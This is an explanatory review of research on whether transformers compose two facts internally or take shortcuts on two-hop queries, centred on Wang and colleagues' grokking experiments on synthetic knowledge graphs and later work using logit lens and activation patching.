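# Do transformers compose facts or take shortcuts? Evidence from synthetic knowledge graphs

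## Two-hop queries and the ways to answer them without composing

A two-hop query is a question that takes two facts to answer, where the second fact is about the person or thing the first one identifies. For example, answering "When was Ana's closest friend born?" takes the fact that Ana's closest friend is Ben and the fact of Ben's birth year. Language models, programs that continue a text by predicting its next word or piece of a word, often answer such questions directly, without writing Ben's name or any other intermediate step. This is usually called implicit reasoning, though a correct answer alone does not prove that the model reasoned. The model may have retrieved Ben and then his birth year, but it may also have memorized the answer from the same question in its training data, or produced a year that happens to be common.

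Nobody can control ordinary training text well enough to separate these possibilities, and *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) makes the case for invented facts on that ground. The experiments on synthetic knowledge graphs go further and invent everything. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, built the artificial world that several later groups have reused. It is a knowledge graph: a set of entities (people, places, years) joined by labelled arrows. Each arrow is an atomic fact, written as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Ana, friend, Ben). A two-hop query names a starting entity and two relations, and one rule fixes its answer:

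(h, r₁, b) and (b, r₂, t) together imply (h, r₁, r₂, t)

Here h is the head entity, t the tail entity and b the bridge entity between them. The query consists of h, r₁ and r₂, and the right answer is t, so b appears in neither. Composition means retrieving b internally and using it to retrieve t. Any other way of reaching the right answer is a shortcut.

### Facts in weights, answers in one pass

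The models in these experiments are transformers, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. A transformer first splits its input into tokens. Wang and colleagues give every entity and every relation its own token, so the query (Ana, friend, city) has three. The transformer then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers that each revise them. Wang and colleagues' standard model has eight layers and vectors of 768 numbers.

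*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens inside a layer. Attention lets each position read only the vectors at its own and earlier positions, and the multilayer perceptron reworks the vector. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model's answer comes from those scores. Each run through the layers produces one token, using only the text of the prompt and the model's weights, which are numbers adjusted during training and fixed afterwards.

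A transformer has stored (Ana, friend, Ben) if its weights turn the input "Ana, friend" into a high score for "Ben"; the weights don't contain a readable list of facts. This makes composition harder, because the layers of a standard transformer run once each, in a fixed order, and each has its own weights. The bridge, Ben, has to emerge early enough to leave some layers for the second retrieval, and those layers must be able to supply the second fact. If only the lower layers can turn "Ben, city" into Ben's city, they have already run by the time Ben is identified.

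Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* that, because the model cannot read later positions, its internal state at "friend" is the same whether the input stops there or goes on to "city". The single-fact question and the first half of the two-hop query share that state, so it is the natural place to look for Ben.

### The compositionality gap

A model that can recall two facts separately often cannot chain them. In 2022 Press and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models on questions about celebrities and other encyclopaedic topics, and named this failure the compositionality gap. They measured it as the share of two-hop queries that a model gets wrong, counting only queries for which it answers both single-fact questions correctly. If a model answers both single-fact questions correctly in 100 cases and fails the combined question in 40 of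 them, the gap is 40%.

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap again on newer models, giving each model ten worked examples before the query. On four kinds of task, including "book, author, year of birth", the gap fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion weights) to 39% for the largest (405 billion). It fell from 74% to 49% across the OLMo 2 models, the largest of which has 32 billion weights. These results contradict Wang and colleagues' summary of the earlier evidence, which was that the gap does not shrink as models grow. The returns do diminish, though, and Khandelwal and Pavlick saw no improvement between the Llama 3 models of 70 and 405 billion weights. OpenAI's o4-mini had a gap of 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, a model of the same generation, but o4-mini generates reasoning text before it answers, so it can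 write down the bridge instead of having to find it internally.

The measure's weakness is that it counts a fact as known after one correct answer, which a model can give by luck or because a particular wording suits it. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) required the same answer to several paraphrases of each single-fact question. This stricter test excluded between 15% and 44% of the cases that the ordinary measure would have accepted. Even then, three models with almost equally stable knowledge failed 0%, 12% and 47% of the shortest questions in the set. Those percentages rest on 17 to 25 questions per model, and the questions ask which of two events came first, so they require comparing two facts and involve no bridge. Still, the results suggest that unstable knowledge widens the gap but doesn't account for all of it.

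With a synthetic knowledge graph, there is little doubt about whether the network knows the individual facts, because the experimenter wrote them all and can test each one. The remaining questions are why a network that can recall each fact would fail to use one to reach the next, and how it gets the right answer when it does.

### A world of six people

A graph small enough to hold in the head shows how much depends on which queries the model has seen.

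| Person | friend | city |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ben | Oslo |
| Ben | Cara | Oslo |
| Cara | Dev | Lima |
| Dev | Ben | Rome |
| Eva | Cara | Oslo |
| Finn | Dev | Oslo |

The table holds twelve atomic facts. It also yields twelve two-hop queries, six for the city of each person's friend and six for the friend of each person's friend. The first hop is always "friend" because no relation in this world starts from a city. Suppose the training data contain all twelve facts but only seven of the two-hop queries with their answers: the city of Ana's friend, the city of Ben's friend, and the friend's friend of everyone except Finn. The other five queries are held out as the test.

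Take (Ana, friend, city). The right answer is Oslo, and a model can reach it in at least three ways.

The model can recall the whole query from memory. The sequence "Ana, friend, city, Oslo" was in the training data, and a network can store it as if it were a thirteenth atomic fact. The model would then give the same answer even if the training data had never included the fact about Ben's city.

The model can guess the most common city. Four of the six people live in Oslo, so if it answers "Oslo" whenever a query ends in "city", it will be right about Ana's friend, and fairly often in general.

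Or it can compose: from Ana to Ben, and from Ben to Oslo.

All three routes produce the same token here, so telling them apart requires different queries. The model has not seen the query (Dev, friend, city). Dev's friend is Ben, so the answer is again Oslo. Recall fails because there is no stored answer, but the guess and composition both produce Oslo, so a correct answer would not show which one the model used. The query (Eva, friend, city) is also unseen, but Eva's friend is Cara, who lives in Lima. Recall fails again, and the guess wrongly produces Oslo. A guess based on friends tending to live in the same city would also produce Oslo, because Eva lives there. Only composition produces Lima.

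In a world with three cities, a model could still answer "Lima" correctly by luck. It could also use regularities in the graph that the experimenter never noticed. The real experiments address both problems by using large, random graphs. Wang and colleagues give each entity 20 randomly chosen relations, each leading to another random entity, so knowing one fact about an entity doesn't help in guessing the next. Their main graph has 2,000 entities, so a guess is very unlikely to be correct.

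### Facts taught alone and facts taught in combination

The query about the city of Eva's friend combines two facts that were not paired in training, though each was part of another training query. The fact (Eva, friend, Cara) was the first step in the query about Eva's friend's friend, and (Cara, city, Lima) was the second step in a query that started from Ben.

In the training plan above, the facts (Finn, friend, Dev) and (Dev, city, Rome) never take part in a two-hop query. Researchers call facts like these out-of-distribution (OOD), and facts that do take part in two-hop training queries in-distribution (ID). OOD facts are still in the training data. The model sees "Dev, city, Rome" as a single fact, just as it sees the others, and after training it will answer "Rome" when given "Dev, city". It just never sees that fact used as a step in a two-hop training query. Venuto and Venuto (2026)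 state this explicitly in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, and Ye and colleagues add that ID and OOD facts involve the same entities and relations. Dev, for example, is also the bridge in the training query about Cara's friend's friend.

(The cities of Ana, Eva and Finn belong to neither group in any useful sense. Nobody in the table names those three as a friend, so no two-hop query can pass through their cities, and these facts do nothing except make Oslo common.)

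Each hop of a test query can use either an ID or an OOD fact, so there are four types of query: ID-ID, ID-OOD, OOD-ID and OOD-OOD. The first label refers to the first hop and the second label to the second hop.

| Type | First fact | Second fact | Test query | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID–ID | (Eva, friend, Cara) | (Cara, city, Lima) | (Eva, friend, city) | Lima |
| OOD–ID | (Finn, friend, Dev) | (Dev, friend, Ben) | (Finn, friend, friend) | Ben |
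| ID–OOD | (Cara, friend, Dev) | (Dev, city, Rome) | (Cara, friend, city) | Rome |
| OOD–OOD | (Finn, friend, Dev) | (Dev, city, Rome) | (Finn, friend, city) | Rome |

Wang and colleagues assigned 95% of their atomic facts to the ID group and 5% to the OOD group, and tested the first and last types in the table. Ye and colleagues added the two mixed types and call the four Test-II, Test-OI, Test-IO and Test-OO. The mixed types help show which step causes a failure. If a model fails on the city of Finn's friend, the problem could be the step from Finn to Dev, the step from Dev to Rome, or both. Cara's friend is also Dev, and the model has practised the step from Cara to Dev. So if it gets the friend of Finn's friend right and the city of Cara's friend wrong, the second step is the likely cause.

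### What would show that a model composes

The weakest standard of evidence in this field is good accuracy on ID–ID queries held out of training, which are unseen combinations of practised facts. Meeting it rules out recall of the whole query and, in a random graph, most guessing. Many claims in the literature rest on this standard alone, but it does not show what happens inside the network. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the bridge inside the 3-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on queries that the model answered correctly. The English opposite showed up clearly in the middle of the computation when the model had to give the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, but the director did not show up at all when it had to give the birth year of a film's director.

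They used the logit lens. A transformer normally converts only its last layer's vector into scores over the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same conversion to a vector from an earlier layer, as if that layer were the last. Suppose a model is processing (Eva, friend, city), and the lens gives "Cara" the highest score when applied to the layer 5 vector at the position of "friend". Then the bridge, Cara, is present at that position and layer, at least in a form the lens can read.

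The lens can miss a bridge entity that the model uses, and it can show one that the model doesn't use. Lincroft and colleagues caution that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first in the middle of the network, and that information the answer depends on may never rank first at any layer. The missing film director is therefore only a hint of a shortcut. The opposite error is better documented. Ye and colleagues read the correct bridge from layer 5 for 92.1% of ID facts at a stage of training when their model had only memorised its data and could answer almost no unseen query. This is not very surprising, because the model has to produce "Cara" when the input is just "Eva, friend", and the state at that position is the same in the two-hop query, so "Cara" will tend to be readable there whether or not later layers use it.

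A stronger standard is a causal test, which changes the bridge inside the network and checks whether the answer changes to match. This can be done with activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the basic procedure. The researcher runs the model on one input and saves its internal states, then runs it on a second input, overwriting the state at one chosen place with the one saved from the first run. The rest of the computation proceeds from there, and the researcher examines the output.

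In the six-person world, the test uses two queries. The first is (Eva, friend, friend), with Cara as the bridge and Dev as the answer. The second is (Ana, friend, city), with Ben as the bridge and Oslo as the answer. We save the state at "friend", right after "Eva", in a middle layer and paste it over the state at "friend" in the run that starts from Ana. If that state represents Cara, and if the upper layers use it to look up a city, the model should now answer "Lima", Cara's city. Lima is neither query's original answer, nor is it the common guess that a damaged computation might fall back on. Ye and colleagues call this design cross-query semantic patching, and they count a swap as successful only when the output is exactly the answer that the transplanted bridge implies. Their test is stricter than the causal tracing of Wang and colleagues, who record how often a state from another run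 changes the answer at all.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, reversed the test. They replaced the bridge state with one for the same bridge from a different fact and checked that the answer stayed the same. In the toy world both Ben and Eva have Cara as their friend, so the state from "Eva, friend" should be able to replace the one in (Ben, friend, city) and still give Lima. Since an unchanged answer could also mean that the model ignores that position, they also overwrote the state with random noise, and accuracy dropped.

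Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two directions of patching, which prove different things. If copying a state from a working run into a failing one restores the right answer, the state was sufficient for the answer in that setting. If copying a state from a failing run into a working one spoils the answer, the original state was necessary. Neither implies the other. For example, the second hop needs both the bridge and the second relation, so spoiling either one ruins a correct answer, but when both are wrong, correcting the bridge alone does not restore the answer. Patching also reveals only what differs between the two inputs, and its results hold for inputs like the ones tested.

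A still stronger standard is needed because a model might pass every swap test on practised facts and fail as soon as a query needs Dev's city. It would then have a mechanism for composing that works on only some of the facts it knows. The strongest standard is success with any known fact in either position, which means getting all four types in the table right. Wang and colleagues use the word systematicity for this ability to apply a rule to knowledge however the model acquired it. We ordinarily expect the same ability of people. Someone who has learned that Dev lives in Rome can say where Finn's friend lives without first practising with Dev's address.

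Each of these standards is stronger than the last only if it includes all the earlier ones. A model can still answer OOD queries correctly by taking a shortcut. For example, Venuto and Venuto cite a training method by Lin and colleagues that produces correct OOD answers. Lin and colleagues themselves attribute its success to a direct mapping from head to tail. A fully convincing demonstration would combine correct answers on all four types with a successful swap of the bridge.

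The timing of the tests also matters. Networks sometimes show grokking, in which they generalise only after training has continued far beyond a perfect fit to the training data. A model of the six-person world might reproduce all twelve facts and all seven training queries without error and still get Eva's friend's city wrong. After many more passes over the same data, it might then correctly answer Lima. Wang and colleagues describe this as a shift from internal pathways that store every trained query whole to pathways that chain atomic facts. Both fit the training data, but the memorising pathways form first. A test at the end of ordinary training could therefore be run while the model still relies on recall. When Ye and colleagues ran their swap test at successive stages, hardly any swaps succeeded in the memorising stage, even though the bridge was already readable with the lens.

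## Training far past memorisation on a random graph of 2,000 entities

Most later work on this question repeats, extends or disputes a 2024 experiment in which Wang and colleagues trained a small transformer on a random knowledge graph and kept training it long after it had fitted the data. The model eventually combined facts in new ways almost perfectly if those facts had appeared in other combinations during training, but it never learned to combine facts it had seen only individually.

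### The graph and the training data

The graph has 2,000 entities, 200 relations and 20 random facts about each entity, which makes 40,000 atomic facts. The 95:5 split assigns 38,000 of them to the ID set and 2,000 to the OOD set. The training data contain all 40,000 facts and a random sample, with answers, of the two-hop queries that join two ID facts.

The experimenters mainly varied the size of that sample. They express it as the inferred-to-atomic ratio, φ, which is the number of two-hop training queries divided by the number of ID facts. In their main run φ is 7.2, so the model sees 7.2 × 38,000 = 273,600 two-hop queries. Zhang and colleagues, who rebuilt the graph with the same settings, list the same number, along with 1,987 OOD–OOD queries for testing. Every training query has one ID fact in its first hop and one in its second, so the average ID fact appears φ times in each position.

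The model has the architecture of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, but starts from random weights, so everything it learns comes from the graph. Each training step uses 512 examples to adjust the weights and make the correct final entity more likely. One pass through all 313,600 examples takes about 610 steps. Training also applies weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps improving the fit.

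### After 14,000 steps, and after 2 million

The model fitted its training data at around 14,000 steps, or 23 passes, with over 99% accuracy on both the atomic facts and the two-hop training queries. Up to that point, its best accuracy on held-out ID–ID queries was 9.2%, well above chance (one in 2,000) but still poor.

Wang and colleagues continued training, and ID–ID accuracy kept rising until it was close to 100% after roughly 700,000 steps, or more than 1,100 passes over the same examples. That was about 50 times as many steps as the model had needed to fit the training data. This late improvement is called grokking, and Power and colleagues first described it in 2022 on small algorithmic tasks. As far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had seen it before in reasoning over stored facts.

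OOD–OOD accuracy showed no sign of improvement, even when the team extended the run to 2 million steps, or over 3,000 passes. In the six-person world, this model would correctly name the city of Eva's friend but not the city of Finn's friend.

In *Grokking of Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, the conference version of the work, Wang, Yue and colleagues acknowledge that they report no error bars and did not repeat the runs extensively. They add that preliminary checks with different random settings gave very similar results. The repetition by Zhang and colleagues gives better reassurance that the results hold. On their rebuilt graph, ID–ID accuracy again rose to 100% long after the model had fitted the training queries, and OOD–OOD accuracy stayed near chance throughout.

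### Changing the data, the model and the weight decay

Wang and colleagues then trained models at six values of φ between 3.6 and 18. ID–ID accuracy rose sooner at higher ratios. At φ = 18, the model reached 96.7% on unseen queries before it had finished fitting the training data, so there was virtually no grokking delay. OOD–OOD accuracy was zero at every ratio.

Raising φ also makes the training set bigger, and earlier explanations of grokking held that a network switches from memorising to generalising once its training set passes a critical size. To test whether size mattered, Wang and colleagues fixed φ at 9.0 and built graphs of 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 entities. The number of passes over the training data between fitting the training queries and solving the unseen ones stayed about the same, although the number of steps rose because a pass over the largest graph takes five times as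 many steps as a pass over the smallest. They concluded that the make-up of the training data, rather than its size, matters here.

Models with 24 and 36 layers generalised in fewer steps than the 8-layer model, but they too scored zero on OOD–OOD queries. A shortage of layers is a poor explanation for this failure, because a 36-layer network should have plenty left after finding the bridge. Weight decay had a clearer effect than depth. Wang and colleagues tried strengths of 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3, and the model generalised sooner with stronger decay.

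Giving every entity its own token could have made the task unrealistically easy, because the model can name the bridge with a single token, whereas real names usually take several tokens and share parts with other names. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with two tokens per entity, like a first and a last name, and let up to 40 entities share each token. The models always generalised on ID–ID queries eventually, but they took longer when more entities shared each token.

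### How many of the possible queries the model sees

φ sounds like a property of the mixture of training examples, and Wang and colleagues treat it as one. In this graph, however, it also fixes how many of all the possible queries the model sees. An ID–ID query consists of an ID fact followed by an ID fact about the first fact's object. There are 38,000 choices for the first fact. The object has 20 facts of its own, of which 19 on average are ID. So the graph contains about 38,000 × 19 = 722,000 ID–ID queries, and φ can't go above 19.

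| φ | Two-hop training queries | Share of all ID–ID queries | Second relations that two routes to one bridge share in training (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 136,800 | 19% | 0.7 |
| 5.4 | 205,200 | 28% | 1.5 |
| 7.2 | 273,600 | 38% | 2.7 |
| 9.0 | 342,000 | 47% | 4.3 |
| 12.6 | 478,800 | 66% | 8.4 |
| 18.0 | 684,000 | 95% | 17.1 |

At φ = 18, the training data contain about 95% of all ID–ID queries, and the test covers part of the remaining 5%. Quick generalisation there is much weaker evidence for composition than slow generalisation at φ = 7.2, where the training data omit 62% of these queries.

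The last column of the table concerns a way to answer unseen queries correctly without using the second atomic fact. In the six-person world, Ben and Eva both have Cara as their friend. The training data include the friend's friend of each, which is Dev both times. A model could learn from this that "Ben, friend" and "Eva, friend" are interchangeable openings. Having also seen that (Ben, friend, city) leads to Lima, it could answer Lima to the unseen query (Eva, friend, city) without using the fact that Cara lives there. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) formalises this kind of substitution. The evidence for a substitution is the number of contexts in which the two openings have led to the same result. In Wang and colleagues' graph, two routes to the same bridge share an average of 2.7 second relations in the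 training data at φ = 7.2, and about 17 at φ = 18.

Chang and colleagues found that this evidence predicts which unseen queries a model gets right. They trained 8-layer GPT-2 models on two-hop examples over random functions. Test queries with little of this evidence improved late, even with very long training, while those with a lot improved much sooner. Inside the network, the representations of openings that led to the same intermediate result formed tight clusters. It is debatable whether this counts as a shortcut. If the network uses one shared state for all openings that lead to Cara, and picks the answer from that state, then the state serves as the bridge, even if the network built it by comparing answers.

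The experiments by Wang and colleagues give good grounds for saying that the graph's total size matters little, but they can't show whether generalisation is driven by φ or by coverage, the share of queries seen in training. In every composition run, each entity has 20 facts and 95% of all facts are ID, so coverage is always φ divided by 19, including on the graphs with 5,000 and 10,000 entities. Separating the two would require changing the number of facts per entity. With 40 facts each, for example, training at φ = 7.2 would cover only 19% of the queries.

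The scaling experiments of Chang and colleagues come close to this test, because the number of facts about each token in their task grows with the number of tokens. They measured how many examples a model needs to get unseen combinations right within 100 passes of fitting its training data. This number grew as the 2.26th power of the number of tokens, while the underlying facts grow as the second power and the possible queries as the third. With ten times as many tokens, a model therefore needs about 1.8 times as many queries per fact, but less than a fifth of the former coverage, the share of all possible queries. The required ratio of queries to facts is closer to constant than the required coverage, though neither is quite constant. This bears on practical uses of φ, such as *Grokking in the Wild* (Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci, 2025), which adds synthetic data to real-world knowledge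 graphs to raise φ.

### How causal tracing found a two-stage circuit

To find out how the network produces its answers, Wang and colleagues examined a model trained at φ = 9.0 as it answered 300 queries from its training set. Recall is enough to answer these queries, and the model gets them right both at the start of grokking and at the end, so any change in how it processes them is a change of method.

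The network's internal states for a three-token query form a grid, with one column for each token (head entity, first relation and second relation) and one row for each layer. Layer 0 holds the input vectors, and the answer appears in layer 8 of the second relation's column. Causal tracing, a form of activation patching, measures how much the answer depends on one cell of this grid. To test the layer 5 state at "friend" in the query (Eva, friend, city), Wang and colleagues run a second query that replaces "friend" with a random relation leading to a different answer. They paste the layer 5 state from that run into the original run and check whether the answer is still Lima. They always replace the token whose column they are testing.

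The causal strength of that state is the share of the 300 queries whose answer changes. Wang and colleagues measured it for layers 1 to 7 in all three columns and repeated the measurements as training went on.

At the start of grokking, when the model had just fitted its training data, swapping the layer 5 state at the first relation had very little effect on the answer. This effect grew during grokking, although the logit lens showed the bridge in that state throughout. At the second relation, the lens showed the layer 5 state increasingly clearly as the relation itself ("city" in the example), which may mean that the lower layers left the relation unprocessed until the bridge was available.

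From these measurements Wang and colleagues derived the path to the answer by elimination. They started with the nine states in layers 0, 5 and 8. Two of the three in layer 8 cannot matter, because nothing reads them on the way to the answer. The layer 5 state at the head entity had too little causal strength to keep. And after grokking, changing the head entity or the first relation did not affect the layer 5 state at the second relation, so there was no link between them to draw. What is left has two stages:

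- In the lower layers, up to layer 5, the network turns "Eva, friend" into Cara and holds her at the position of "friend". The position of "city" keeps hold of "city".
- In the upper layers, from 5 to 8, the network combines Cara with "city" and produces Lima at the last position.

Before grokking, the model has only the first stage of this path. It can already identify Cara, but its answer to the two-hop query doesn't depend on her, and Wang and colleagues infer that the model still relies mostly on recall. It builds the second stage during grokking.

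The experiment with two-token names supports this reading, though Wang and colleagues don't spell out how. It is evidence against the objection that the bridge is readable at "friend" only because the model is about to output it. With two-token names, the model only has to output the first name at that position to continue the atomic fact. Wang and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads information out of a state, to find the last name there. The probe improved throughout grokking and ended up perfect. The upper layers need the last name to tell apart the 40 entities that share a first name.

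Zhang and colleagues also found this circuit in their own model. They used the logit lens, and layer 5 again separated the two hops. By that layer, the bridge had a high probability at the first relation. In later layers, at the position of the second relation, the probability of the relation token fell and that of the answer rose. The dividing layer shifted only in the early memorising stage.

### Storing 313,600 items or 80,000

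Wang and colleagues explain why a network that can fit its training data by memorising would ever switch to another method. They compare how much each method has to store, following a general account of grokking that Varma and colleagues proposed in 2023.

A network that memorises stores all 40,000 atomic facts and a separate answer for every two-hop training query. At φ = 7.2 this comes to 40,000 + 273,600 = 313,600 items. A network that composes stores the 40,000 facts in its lower layers, for the first hop, and a second copy in its upper layers of every fact that serves as a second hop. The second copy holds about 38,000 facts, since no training query uses the 2,000 OOD facts. The total is therefore about 78,000 items, a quarter of what memorising requires.

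Weight decay penalises large weights, so over a long training run it favours the method that works with smaller ones. The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, may itself be biased in the same direction. On this account, grokking happens as a circuit with smaller weights slowly replaces the memorising circuit.

The account fits several of the results. A higher φ adds to what a memorising network must store, while a composing network still needs to store at most 80,000 items. At φ = 18 the memorising network must store 724,000, and generalisation is correspondingly quick. A larger graph with the same φ multiplies both totals by the same factor, so composing saves the same proportion of storage, which is why extra entities don't speed up generalisation. The account also implies that stronger weight decay should bring the switch forward, and it did. At a φ of about 1, memorising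 would take no more storage than composing, so there would be no pressure to switch, but Wang and colleagues tried no ratio below 3.6.

The count is only a stand-in for what weight decay acts on. It counts every item equally and leaves out the lookup machinery, which Wang and colleagues argue is small by comparison once there are many facts. They also did not measure how much their networks actually store.

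Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, tried to determine whether a transformer stores each fact once, stores it twice, or stores every two-hop answer separately. They trained networks with 250,000 to 15 million weights on questions about invented people. Earlier work had found that a transformer can hold about two bits of factual information per weight. If so, the number of questions that a network of a given size can master should depend on which storage method it uses. Their results fitted two copies of each fact much better than either alternative.

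This independently supports the storage argument, with some reservations. On single-fact questions, their networks held about 1.6 bits per weight instead of two. They also used probes to look for the bridge inside the networks and did not find it, even in models whose storage and test results both pointed to composition. Their work therefore supports the claim about double storage more strongly than the claim about where in the network the bridge appears.

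Researchers also disagree about whether long training causes the circuit to form. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that high accuracy after long training and the formation of the reasoning path can occur independently.

### Why the upper layers lack the OOD facts

The model can compose facts that it stores in both its lower and upper layers, which explains why it fails to compose OOD facts. For example, the lower layers can store the OOD fact that Dev lives in Rome, which lets the model complete "Dev, city" correctly. But no training query has Dev as its bridge and "city" as its second relation, so the upper layers never have to supply Rome when Dev appears as an internal state. A second copy of the fact would take up storage without improving the fit on any training example, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the network does not store one there.

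When the test query (Finn, friend, city) arrives, the lower layers should still identify Finn's friend as Dev, because this lookup needs only the first copy of the fact. The model must then retrieve Dev's city, Rome, in later layers that don't store it. Wang and colleagues checked the first step and found that, on OOD–OOD queries, the layer 5 state at the first relation still encoded the correct bridge, and the state at the second relation still encoded that relation. The second hop therefore has all the input it needs, and the failure comes after layer 5.

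This also explains why longer training and a larger network didn't help. More training pushes the network further towards compact storage, which leaves out the second copy. A 36-layer network has more upper layers, but training still doesn't favour storing Dev's city in them.

Zhang and colleagues refine the explanation by examining what the upper layers do when the model answers a single-fact question. They tried to predict the final state from the layer 5 state with a linear map, which can only rescale and mix the numbers in a vector. The prediction was almost perfect for single facts but clearly worse for two-hop queries. So for "Dev, city", the network has essentially computed the answer, Rome, by layer 5, and the upper layers only pass it to the output. Repeating the fact trains those layers to pass on a finished answer, but not to perform the step they would need for Finn, which is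 to find Rome from Dev and "city".

If this is right, an OOD fact should cause errors when it is the second hop but not when it is the first. Wang and colleagues could not confirm this because they did not test queries that mix ID and OOD facts. As a remedy, they tried a variant in which the upper four layers share weights with the lower four. Its OOD–OOD accuracy rose, but much more slowly than its ID–ID accuracy.

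### Comparing two facts instead of chaining them

Wang and colleagues used a second task to test a more general possibility, that a transformer can't use a fact in any inference if it learned that fact only in isolation. This task also takes two stored facts but doesn't chain them. There are now 1,000 entities with 20 attributes each, and every attribute takes one of 20 ordered values. An atomic fact might be that Ana's age is 41. A query names an attribute and two entities, and the answer is one of three labels, such as "younger", "contemporary" or "older". Here 90% of the facts are ID and 10% are OOD, and the OOD facts again appear in training only on their own.

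At φ = 7.2 the model again generalised only long after it had fitted its training data, but here it also learned to compare entities whose values it knew only from OOD facts. With 20 equally likely values, a model that always answered "younger" would be right in 47.5% of cases, whereas a guess in the composition task is almost never right. OOD accuracy rose well above 47.5%, while in the composition task it stayed at zero.

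Causal tracing and the logit lens suggest why. After grokking, the lower layers retrieve the two values in parallel, and by layer 5 the state at each entity's position holds that entity's value. The second value does not depend on which entity came first. Meanwhile, the model prepares the three possible labels at the attribute's position. The upper layers then compare the two values and select a label.

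The two retrievals don't depend on each other, so both can happen in the lower layers, where the network stores its facts. The network needs only one copy of each fact, and it stores OOD facts in the same place as ID facts and retrieves them in the same way. The upper layers only need to encode the order of the values. They can learn from ID entities that 41 is less than 57 and then apply this to any pair of people, whereas in the composition task they need a separate entry for each combination of bridge and relation.

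In the comparison task, a φ of 7.2 gives about 130,000 training comparisons, less than 1% of the roughly 16 million possible between ID facts. The same ratio covers 38% of the queries in the composition task. The model generalises in both, so this kind of delayed generalisation does not always require high coverage. The contrast supports only limited conclusions, though, because the comparison rule is far smaller than a second copy of a knowledge graph.

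In a harder version of the task, Wang and colleagues left the OOD facts out of training and supplied only a sample of comparisons between OOD and ID entities. They then tested the model on comparisons between two OOD entities. For example, suppose the training data states that Gus (OOD) is younger than Ana (ID) and that Ben (ID) is younger than Hal (OOD). If the stored ages show that Ana is younger than Ben, then Gus must be younger than Hal. The trained model answered 99.3% of such queries correctly. It also gave most of the withheld values correctly when queried for them directly.

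GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two leading language models at the time, scored between 11.3% and 37.3% on the same queries with the relevant facts in the prompt. Random guessing gives 33.3%. Both models are long out of date, and the comparison was uneven because they had to search thousands of unfamiliar statements in one reading, while the small network had trained on its facts at length. The small network's result is more informative because the network used the same parallel circuit as in the easier version. It had worked out the missing values during training and could then retrieve them like any other stored fact.

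## Whether long training is what produces composition

Wang and colleagues state in their abstract that transformers learn to reason implicitly "only through grokking", but at φ = 18 their own model needed no long wait. In January 2026, He and colleagues asked whether the wait is worthwhile. They claim that models that have not grokked follow the same internal path on ID queries as models that have. They also claim that grokking and the composing circuit can occur without each other, and that even a mature circuit carries over only partly to newly taught facts.

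### A retest with shared layers

He and colleagues rebuilt Wang and colleagues' main graph and trained at φ = 18. Their transformer shares parameters between layers, so the same weights process the vectors more than once, and a fact stored in those weights is in principle available for either hop. They don't report how many layers the model has, how often it reuses them or how many times they repeated each run. The number of runs matters because researchers usually report grokking from single training runs, as Ootani (2026) points out in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*.

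The change of model also changes what "grokking" refers to. Wang and colleagues use the word for the late rise in accuracy on ID–ID queries, while He and colleagues use it for the late rise on OOD–OOD queries, which occurs in a transformer with shared layers but never in a standard one. To track the bridge, He and colleagues use the logit lens and count the bridge as found when an intermediate layer's state decodes to the right entity.

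Their main run went through three stages:

- By about 100,000 steps the model had fitted its training data.
- Over the next 200,000 steps the bridge became consistently readable in the intermediate layers on OOD–OOD queries.
- The model then slowly learned to use the bridge to reach the answer, and its accuracy settled only after a million steps.

They compared this run with models that received extra training queries. In the six-person world, the OOD facts are (Finn, friend, Dev) and (Dev, city, Rome), and the test query is (Finn, friend, city). "Both-hop augmentation" adds queries that pair each OOD fact with an ID fact, such as (Finn, friend, friend), where the OOD fact is the first hop, and (Cara, friend, city), where it is the second. "Second-hop augmentation" adds only queries of the second kind. The test query stays out of training in both cases.

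### Is the path the same before and after?

With both-hop augmentation, the model solved the test queries within 300,000 steps, and the bridge was readable on every query it answered correctly. He et al. conclude that this model and the one trained for a million steps reason in the same way. They think the path forms early for ID facts, and grokking only extends it to the remaining memorised facts.

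This contradicts the part of the 2024 account that describes grokking as a change of method, from recalling whole queries to chaining facts. The evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong, for two reasons.

Wang et al. saw the change of method at φ = 9.0, where generalisation came late. He et al. chose φ = 18, partly because a standard model generalises there without the delay. If their shared-layer model behaves similarly, it already handles ID–ID queries well when it counts as "non-grokked", which leaves no memorising stage to compare with the later one. Their claim is also about ID queries, but their plots don't trace the bridge on those queries. The augmented run comes closest, because the facts it labels OOD have been trained in both positions and are effectively ID.

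The other reason is that He and colleagues used the logit lens and did no patching, so their results show that a readable bridge goes together with a correct answer, but not that the answer depends on the bridge. This matters because in Wang and colleagues' model, the bridge was readable well before the answer depended on it. A researcher with only the lens would have concluded that the path was the same before and after the change that causal tracing detected.

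Zhang and colleagues ran their patching test on two-hop training queries throughout the training of a standard model with separate layers. They swapped in a bridge state from a different fact. They also replaced the state at the second relation with one from a query that has a different answer, in case the original state already contained the memorised answer. The model could then be right only by combining the new bridge with the relation. It rarely did so in the memorising stage, and its success rate rose along with accuracy on unseen ID–ID queries. This part of the 2024 account is therefore correct for standard transformers at moderate φ, which do change how they answer training queries. Whether models with shared layers also change at φ = 18 is still unknown, but a patching experiment on the existing models could probably settle it.

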